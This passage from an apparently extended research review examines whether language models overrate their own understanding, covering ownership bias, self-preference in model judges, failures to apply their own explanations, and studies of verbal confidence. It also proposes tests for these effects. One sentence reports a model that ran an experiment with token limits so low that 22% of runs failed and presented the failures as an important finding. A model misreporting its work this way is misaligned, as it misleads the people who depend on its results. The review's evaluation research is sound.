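The pattern could also come from using a second model as a judge to score beliefs. Written arguments often open cautiously and end with a firm conclusion, so a reader might see a belief growing stronger when only the style has changed. The judge's scores correlated well with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72), but they saw the same text and could have had the same impression. Asking the tested model for its own probability at the start and the end, in separate conversations, would show whether the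 pattern still appears without a judge.

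## Does a model overrate what it has written?

When a model gives its second rating, it is usually judging an explanation it has just written. If it favors its own text, the rating could stay high after a poor explanation. A researcher would then see no drop, even if the model would have found the same faults in someone else's explanation.

### The same answer from the model or the user

The input to a chat model labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the model. A researcher can therefore put the same words under either label and see whether the model's confidence in them changes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open-weight models (models anyone can download) and multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For each of the four options, they asked the model how confident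 it was that the option was correct, once with the option in the model's earlier reply and once with it in the user's message.

The researchers measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. They later ran the same test on GPT-5.2, which is not open-weight.

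| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average of the six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The researchers call a model's tendency to overrate what it has written ownership bias. It appeared in every model, but its size depended heavily on how they asked the model for its confidence. Within each family, the larger model had less bias on P(True), but the larger Qwen and Gemma models had much more bias than the smaller ones when they stated their confidence as a percentage.

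The bias also appeared when models had to write their own answers instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The average gap was 10 to 20 points on mathematical word problems, 8 to 20 points on the 57-subject questions without the options, and 8 to 11 points on questions about common misconceptions.

A bias of this size could easily hide a drop like those found in people. Average drops in people's ratings have mostly been between 0.2 and 1 point on a scale from 1 to 7, or 3% to 17% of the scale's range. The comparison is rough because confidence in an answer is not the same as rated understanding.

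On the multiple-choice questions, a model's "own" answer is just the one that appears in its reply. The researchers put each of the four options there in turn, including those the model would never have chosen. They suggest that models trust an answer because they seem to have produced it. If so, the inference is fairly sensible, since a model that answers better than chance has some reason to trust its past choices, but it rests on the false premise that the model chose the answer.

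The wording also differed slightly. When asking for a percentage, for example, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so part of the gap could come from the word "your".

### Moving the answer into the user's message

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered the six models' ECE by an average of 10 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 26 for phrases, without retraining.

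However, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration here. Only one option in four was correct, so the average confidence should have been 25%. It was between about 50% and 79% for the model's "own" answers and between 34% and 61% for the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. If a model starts out underconfident, as Michael and colleagues found on easy tests, lowering its confidence would make its calibration worse.

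The paper does not report AUROC, so it is harder to tell whether the remedy helps a model separate right answers from wrong ones. It apparently does in some cases. One group of wrong answers received almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's message, but up to 60% when they appeared in the model's reply.

The remedy also doesn't address the main cause of miscalibration in these models. In a separate comparison based on answer probabilities, post-training raised expected calibration error by an average of 13 points, and the chat format added only 3 more.

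All of these questions had definite right answers, and nobody has shown that the remedy works for explanations. A model has more places to find a mistake in a paragraph about a lock than in a single-letter answer, which might weaken the bias. But the paragraph also contains more of the model's own phrasing, which might preserve the bias wherever the paragraph appears.

### Changing an answer that is still visible

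Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how models reconsider answers they actually chose. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then invited it to change its answer. They sometimes left the first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

The second message also described advice from another language model, along with that model's accuracy. The researchers had invented both the adviser and its advice. In the message, the adviser picked the same answer or the opposite one, or its answer was hidden too.

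Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When its first answer was visible and the advice was hidden, it never changed its answer. When the advice was to switch, it switched 85% of the time with its first answer hidden and 39% with it visible.

The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the two options, adjusted to improve calibration. They then compared the model's final confidence in its first choice with what Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time picks A. The new probability of B should be:

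(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

Confidence should therefore fall by 7 points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have, which would lower its confidence to about 61% in this example. It reacted to supporting advice almost correctly. The table shows how far the model's final confidence was above or below the ideal.

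| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Same answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposite answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In the last row, two errors partly cancel out. Opposing advice made the model much too unsure, while seeing its own answer made it too sure, so its final confidence was only moderately too high. The same could happen after an explanation. A model might be overconfident because it can see its own text, but lower its rating because being asked to rate itself again sounds like criticism. An average drop close to zero could then be the result of two large, opposing effects.

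A model can be asked to reconsider without being criticized. When both the first answer and the advice were hidden, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. A neutral request for a second rating may therefore do little harm, but asking "Are you sure?" could have a large effect.

Confidence measured from the probability of an option may partly reflect repetition, because a model may be more likely to write "b" if "b" is already in the context. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this by asking a model to pick the even number out of two. It switched answers 74.5% of the time when they replaced its answer with the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was evidently still using the question and not just repeating the answer in the context.

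In another experiment, the model was told that the visible answer came from a different model. It changed that answer 33% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31%). The bias therefore depended on the model taking the answer as its own, not just seeing it.

Models might repeat their answers because speakers in their training text tend to be consistent, without being any more confident that the answers are right. The ownership-bias experiments make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the models had to judge whether an answer was correct instead of giving it again.

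### Preferring one's own work

A model might also favor its own text because of how it is written, even without a label. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes a test in which a model scores its own summary of an article and another model's from 1 to 5. If it gives its own a 3 and the other a 2, the other summary's share of the total is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A share below 0.5 means the model scored its own summary higher. This alone doesn't show bias, because the model's summary may be better.

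In the same work, GPT-4 recognized its own text much better than two weaker models did. Putting an explanation in the user's message may therefore not hide who wrote it, especially from a capable model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more so.

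A clearer test would ask a model to compare its own work with human work known to be better. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model preferred its own output to an employee's work that did meet the standard, higher quality by Epoch's standard could not explain the preference, but a difference in taste between the model and Epoch might. If Claude also preferred GPT's work to the employee's, the preference would be for models' work in general, not specifically for its own.

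*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of testing in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An explanation could go wrong in a similar way if the model makes an early mistake and treats it as established when judging the rest.

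### Rating one explanation under three names

To measure ownership bias in the explanation test, a researcher can show the model the same explanation attributed to three different sources. After the model explains the cylinder lock, the researcher starts three new conversations. In one, the explanation appears as the model's own earlier reply. In another, the user's message presents it as the user's own. In the third, the user's message attributes it to another language model. The researcher ends each conversation by asking the model for the probability that a grader will pass the explanation.

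The comparison needs this forecast because the 7-point question does not work under all three names. "How well do you understand this lock?" is about the model's own understanding, whoever wrote the explanation. The grade depends only on the text, so the correct forecast is the same under every name.

Suppose three models each write 100 explanations, of which 55 pass, and give these average forecasts:

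| Model | Before explaining | As its own | As the user's | As another model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Models D and E look identical in the ordinary test, because both forecasts drop by only 0.02. But Model D's forecast is 0.22 lower when the explanation appears under someone else's name, so without ownership bias it would have dropped by 0.24. Model E's forecast is the same whoever the author is. Model E has no ownership bias, but it does not detect that almost half of its explanations fail.

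Model F's results show why the test needs more than two names. If the researcher compared only Model F's explanations with the user's, the model would seem to underrate its own work by 0.19. The third forecast shows that it instead overrates the user's explanations, perhaps because post-training rewarded it for pleasing people.

Model D's averages don't show why it gave lower ratings when the text no longer appeared to be its own. It may have detected real faults, or it may rate everything lower that seems to come from another author. The researcher can check by looking separately at the explanations that passed and those that failed.

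| Model D's forecasts | Explanations that passed | Explanations that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As its own | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| As the user's, if it found faults | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| As the user's, if it marked everything down | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The average forecast is 0.56 in each of the last two rows. In the first, the model lowers its forecast mostly for explanations that failed, so the text contained signs of failure that the model had missed because of ownership bias. In the second, the model is no better at telling good explanations from bad ones, and its average is close to the pass rate only because it happened to lower its forecasts by about the right amount. If the model also becomes much less confident in the expert account when it appears under the user's name, it is probably lowering its forecasts because of who the author is.

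The "own" version differs from the other two in both the label and the position of the text. A fourth conversation can separate these two effects by putting the explanation in the user's message with a note that the model wrote it earlier. If the forecast stays near 0.78, the label is responsible, but if it falls to about 0.56, the position matters more.

A model may still recognize its own style under any of these labels. The researcher can therefore add explanations by a different model that received the same grades, and present them under the same three labels. If the tested model gives higher forecasts to the explanations it wrote, whatever the label, it is favoring something in the text itself.

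## Can a model explain something and then fail to use it?

An illusion of understanding is an overestimate, so a test for it needs a measure of what the model actually understands. The grade for the lock explanation is one such measure, but it works only if a model that explains a mechanism well can also use its explanation, which isn't guaranteed. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes two models that explained perfectly how to compare decimals but did not reliably compare them correctly. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, used comparing 9.90 with 9.11 as a worked example in its explanation.

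### Why a fluent explanation may give no warning

People usually notice when they get stuck on an explanation, but a model can keep writing even if it couldn't answer a question about the text. Its explanation may then contain no pause or gap that would lead it to lower its second rating.

In the Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI says that for people "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text." Dziri and colleagues had asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text and images, and the models often answered wrongly. The claim about people is a little too strong, since a student can recite a definition of entropy without understanding it. But hardly anyone has memorized an explanation of how a sewing machine works, so people who explain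 it usually have to work it out.

Models sometimes get visibly stuck, as one did on the flu problem in Finlay and colleagues' paper. A mistake in mathematics often leads to a contradiction in the written work, but a mistake about a spring or a lever seldom contradicts the next sentence.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared a model's explanations with measurements. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by choosing settings for a compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions), and explained why each choice should help. The choices worked 72% of the time, but the measurements matched the explanation only 41% of the time. In one case, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but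 the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

The opposite happened when the model chose settings for training neural networks. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but only 60% of its choices improved the results. These figures are approximate, because a measurement can match an explanation by coincidence. Chacón Sartori also did not score the coherence of the explanations, but assumed it was equal because the model had to write them all in the same structured format.

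### Quizzing a model on its own explanation

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, checked whether models could answer questions based on their own explanations. They took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The same model carried out every step:

1. It wrote a detailed explanation of a concept, such as graph theory.
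2. It received the explanation back and wrote multiple-choice questions based only on that text, with an answer key.
3. It reworded each question three times.
4. It answered every version without seeing the explanation.

A model's accuracy is how often its answers matched its own key. The paper gives accuracy for its five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only in charts. Accuracy was lower than on MMLU-Pro itself, and it fell most in subjects where the models had done well, such as biology and psychology. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36 (p = 0.003). Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro suggest that the method could therefore rank models without an outside set of questions, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 13% of the variation in scores.

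They also measured how consistently each model answered the four versions of a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.85, the score a model would get if it answered one of the four versions differently for 60% of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97, which is equivalent to doing so for 12% of questions.

The fall in accuracy may come partly from the question format. An MMLU-Pro question has one correct option, but these questions could have several, and the model had to select them all. In the paper's example about graph theory, five of ten options are correct. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

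The generated questions can also be faulty. The answer key for the graph theory question marks a statement about complete graphs as correct, although the accompanying explanation never mentions them. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro reply that the explanation, question and answer all come from the same model's knowledge, so a mismatch reveals an inconsistency even if the question is flawed. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a model that understands the material can still choose an answer that isn't in the key when a question has two defensible answers.

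A high score can also mislead, because a model that consistently applies a false explanation, such as that cylinder locks work by magnets, could answer all its own questions "correctly".

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead judged the answers against outside standards in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

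The argument starts with why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong in a predictable way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

In the formal version, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a smallest set of examples such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on the set agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set but not everywhere else. So exams written for people are a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

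The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
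|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 28% |
| Generate | Write a game with a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap so that a poem becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The first reported rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers rescaled it so that 1 would mean guessing.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

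GPT-4o stated the rule correctly and judged the pair of words correctly, but its choice broke the rule. A grader who saw only the explanation would have passed the model, and if the model had rated its own understanding highly, the grader would have thought the rating accurate.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 2%.

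### Do such errors show a lack of understanding?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often people would fail the same tasks. The post also calls the doubled failure rate confusing. However, its corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled, so it understates those failure rates as 20%.

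Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated two of the objections. To show that the tasks were not too hard, they gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, such as offering "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. But these examples are hand-picked and cannot replace a human error rate. To show that their results did not depend on treating one correct definition as evidence of understanding, they also required up to four correct classifications. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

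Some tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. The test on psychological biases used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists voted on which biases each post showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the psychologists' labels 31% of the time, yet made no mistakes in the 22 tasks where it had to write or edit examples of the same biases. Ambiguous posts seem to explain the disagreement better than a failure to understand the biases.

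The generation tasks had extra conditions, such as starting every sentence with a verb. One condition for symmetric games required every payoff, across both players, to be a different number. But in a symmetric game, players who make the same choice receive the same payoff, so no symmetric game can meet this condition if it is read literally.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives a clearer case. Models had to write a passage with a palindrome structure, in which each pair of matching sentences had the same number of words. Claude 4.7 Opus followed the structure but miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. Llama 405B repeated its first three sentences in reverse order and scored a perfect 1.0. These scores don't show that Llama understood palindromes better.

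A model can also give a correct answer while misunderstanding the problem. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the bottom shape in a stack. It picked the color that filled its area least densely, which gave the right answer for that puzzle but would fail on slightly different ones.

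Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a lack of competence only if no other explanation is equally good. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, for example, that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the wording is confusing.

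Sometimes a model has stored knowledge but cannot use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) studied models that had memorized new facts in training but could not use them in multi-step reasoning. Moving the network's internal representations of those facts to different layers recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Why a model fails to use its knowledge matters less in a test of self-rated understanding than it does in philosophy. If understanding is an ability, as Ylikoski holds, then a model that cannot use its knowledge of locks overrates itself when it rates its understanding of them at 7, even if the knowledge is stored in the network. But a model that fails because it miscounts words has shown, at most, that it overrates its understanding of counting.

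### Results from 2026

Newer models have replaced all those tested in the two 2025 papers. More recent work suggests that the gap between knowing and using has become small on some tasks but remains large on others. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on cancer cases. In 3% to 9% of items, depending on the model, the model's reasoning included the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. In some of these cases, several treatments were acceptable and the model asked for more information, which may be sensible caution.

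The gap was much larger in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), where a Llama model recognized what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted or judged the character's behavior only 27.5% of the time.

Harder questions often require both more knowledge and more skill in applying it. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) separated the two using Korean exam questions. They listed the rules and facts behind a question, then generated new questions that required the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. In some, for example, two rules seemed to cover a case and the model had to decide which one did. The share of three Korean models' wrong answers caused by misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. The models still made such errors when they were given the knowledge. However, Kim and colleagues kept only questions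 that a weaker model answered wrongly, so the results do not show how common these errors are in ordinary use.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice flaws in an explanation. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematical problems but left the final answers unchanged. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted information from the problem that the solution relied on. Nine models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and 195 people graded the solutions.

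| Task | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a correct solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Reject bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Reject bad reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the last row, while GPT 5 scored 51.6%. Models often solved the problem themselves and approved the solution after its answer matched theirs. In smaller open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activations produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one. This often reversed the verdict, so the right answer helped cause the mistaken approval.

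Some of the planted flaws are debatable. People were close to chance at spotting a missing step, perhaps because written mathematics often skips steps. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The supposedly circular solution is full of invented principles, but it also states that 20 is the number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, which seems generous but not absurd. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because they received only the easier problems.

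### Three checks for a mechanism

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that a test of understanding must check whether someone's competence transfers to new and counterfactual tasks. For a mechanism, these tasks could be predicting how it would behave without one of its parts, diagnosing a fault, and finding an error in an explanation.

The freewheel in a bicycle's rear hub, for example, lets the wheel keep turning when the rider stops pedaling. The chain turns a sprocket, and small spring-loaded levers called pawls connect the sprocket to the wheel. When the rider pedals, the pawls catch on slanted teeth and drive the wheel. When the wheel turns faster than the sprocket, the pawls slide over the teeth and click.

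- **Remove a part.** What happens to pedaling, coasting and the rim brakes if someone takes out all the pawls? The pedals no longer drive the wheel, but the bicycle can still coast and brake. The last two catch a model that predicts that everything will fail.
- **Diagnose a fault.** The rider stops pedaling on a hill, but the pedals keep going around. What is wrong? The freewheel has jammed, so the wheel is dragging the sprocket and chain with it.
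- **Find a planted error.** "When the rider stops pedaling, the wheel turns faster than the sprocket, so the pawls lock into the teeth and the bicycle coasts." The bicycle does coast, but only because the pawls slide over the teeth.

In the last check, explanations that contain an error should still give the correct outcome, because Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong outcome would make the error much easier to find. About half the explanations should contain no error, since otherwise a model that always objects would get a perfect score. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models rejected some correct definitions and missed some false ones.

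The training text of leading models may cover all the common faults, so the researcher should also alter the mechanism. If someone fits the whole ratchet backwards, pedaling forward will no longer drive the wheel, but pushing the bicycle forward will turn the pedals. Few repair guides discuss this, but a model can work it out from how the pawls and teeth interact.

The model should have room to reason and no extra rules about format. In another of Mancoridis and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was told that two sides of a triangle were 7 and 2 and had to reply with a single number for the third. It answered 4, but the third side must be between 5 and 9. It might have avoided the mistake if it had been allowed to write out the arithmetic. A few bicycle mechanics should answer the questions first, to reveal any that are ambiguous.

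The researcher can then ask each question again with the expert account in the context. If the model now answers correctly, it probably lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it the first time. If it still fails, it probably cannot apply the account.

Finally, the model should forecast its score on these checks before and after explaining the freewheel, as well as the grade for its explanation. Suppose 90% of its explanations pass, but it answers only half the checks correctly. If it forecasts 90% for both, it correctly predicts how well it explains but overestimates how well it can use the explanation by 40 percentage points.

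## Do the ratings reflect the model's own state?

When a model rates its understanding of a cylinder lock at 6, the rating might depend on an internal state that reflects how well that model can explain locks. The model might instead be estimating how hard locks are to explain, which would be much the same for any model, or repeating the way people talk about what they know, whatever the topic. A drop in the rating after the model tries to explain the lock would mean something different in each case, and one rating could mix all three. Most of the evidence again concerns confidence in answers, not rated understanding.

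### Confidence that forms before anyone asks for it

The best evidence for an internal source comes from experiments in which researchers changed activations inside models and observed the effect on the ratings. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model evaluates its answer only when someone asks for its confidence, or does so as it finishes answering and looks up the result later.

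They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question and the model's answer, then a line break, then a request for a rating. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If those activations already determine the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before it read the request.

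The researchers first used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations. At the line break, they added the average difference between activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. This raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Doing the same at the next token had no effect. They also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model then stated lower confidence, even though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed.

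Finally, they blocked the position that produces the rating from drawing on selected parts of the text. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed up to 21% with a short prompt. It had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information had already spread to the hundred or so tokens between the line break and the rating.

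The stored evaluation is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. However, average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

If the second rating in the explanation test works this way, a drop could reflect a real evaluation of the explanation. The first rating would have to come from some other signal, so the two ratings might differ partly because the model computes them from different signals.

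Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden activations without changing the visible text, and found evidence that the change itself caused the model's reports of it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) criticizes an earlier experiment of this kind, arguing that models may notice only that something is unusual, not that someone has changed their activations.

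### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A rating is more believable as a report of an internal state if that state also guides behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o answered all of them and got 63.7% right. When the researchers let it decline and told it that it was "better to be safe than sorry", it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

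The model's confidence in the first round, based on token probabilities, predicted well which questions it would decline in the second. An extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. The model also adjusted how often it declined when the researchers told it to decline below a stated level of confidence, but it was too cautious. When told to decline below 46% confidence, it still declined about half the time when its confidence was 80%.

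To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. It declined to answer 66.5% of questions when they pushed its activations strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed them strongly toward high confidence. This difference is less surprising given how they built the steering pattern. They compared cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with cases where it barely did, so the pattern probably contained part of the decision to answer or decline.

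The findings on verbal confidence are more relevant here. In all four models tested, verbal confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So what models say about their confidence is connected to what they do. The researchers also controlled for difficulty, but they measured it by GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs, so the result leaves open whether another model's confidence would have predicted GPT-4o's choices just as well.

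### Willingness to stand by an answer

A state can guide a model's behavior without being an estimate of whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence without telling them that a decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

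Verbal confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across 46 comparisons covering eight models and four sets of questions. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

A gap like this could arise automatically. For example, if a model stands by every answer it rates above 70, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, regardless of how well they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore took four models that did not write reasoning traces and removed the part of their verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

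This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information a model has about whether its answer is correct. That is reasonable for these four models, where token probabilities were the better guide to correctness. It is less reasonable for reasoning models, because the reasoning trace usually determines the answer before the model gives it.

Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. A simple classifier using activations from just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether the answer was right (0.66). With activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, the classifier's AUROC for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer was only 0.68. Most of the relevant state evidently forms during or just after the answer.

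A drop in the explanation test could therefore mean that the model had become less likely to stand by its explanation, even though it had detected no problem with it. A researcher could check this by letting the model withdraw its explanation for a small penalty. If low second ratings predicted withdrawals but not failing grades, the drop would reflect the model's commitment to its explanation rather than its understanding.

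### Do models only know what is hard for everyone?

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, make the strongest case that models judge the question's difficulty rather than their own ability. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, without trying a question, whether it in particular can answer it. This ability must go beyond knowing which questions are hard for models in general.

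One study asked 20 models from several developers to say, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then had them try. Suppose one model says yes to 70% of the questions and another to 40%. If they judge difficulty similarly and the second is just more cautious, the first will also say yes to nearly every question the second does. Results on the factual benchmarks came close to this pattern. On general-knowledge questions, a single shared difficulty scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' judgments. The study found no such scale for mathematics, where the method's assumptions also failed.

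Moran and Whiting then looked at questions that one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it could not. If these predictions reflected self-knowledge, the first model should do better on those questions. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the relationship is perfect. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. For pairs of models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark but one.

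The exception was another set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. Nearly all of that average came from pairs in which only one model had training in reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering. This is another reason to turn off reasoning traces for the first rating.

In seven further comparisons, Moran and Whiting asked a model 20 times whether it could answer each question, then tested whether its own judgments or the average judgment of all the models better predicted its success. The average was the better predictor in six comparisons and practically tied in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.62 for its own judgments and 0.75 for the average. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparisons, because averaging many judgments removes noise and so can predict better even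 when the model does know something extra about itself. Yes-or-no answers also hide differences between two models that both say yes.

The models' shared sense of difficulty was also not very accurate. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between their shared confidence and their shared performance was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that divided the models.

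If ratings of understanding work like this, the first rating estimates how well models usually explain locks. The explanation then adds information about one attempt, and a lower second rating corrects the general estimate. Any competent reader of the explanation could make the same correction, so the drop would not show that the model had discovered something about itself.

The models may still have some private knowledge that their answers do not express. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations for the same question. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the three main models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model would succeed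 usually predicted another's success too.

The researchers therefore tested the classifiers on questions that only one of the two models got right. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none in mathematics. The 5% may overstate the advantage, because on these questions any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed misleads the classifier that uses them. Still, the factual result agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that P(IK) contained a little information specific to each model. Explaining a lock takes both recall and reasoning, so either the factual or the mathematical result might apply.

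### Ratings that follow the wording

Ratings can also change when the task stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, the model described its state in words and rated it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

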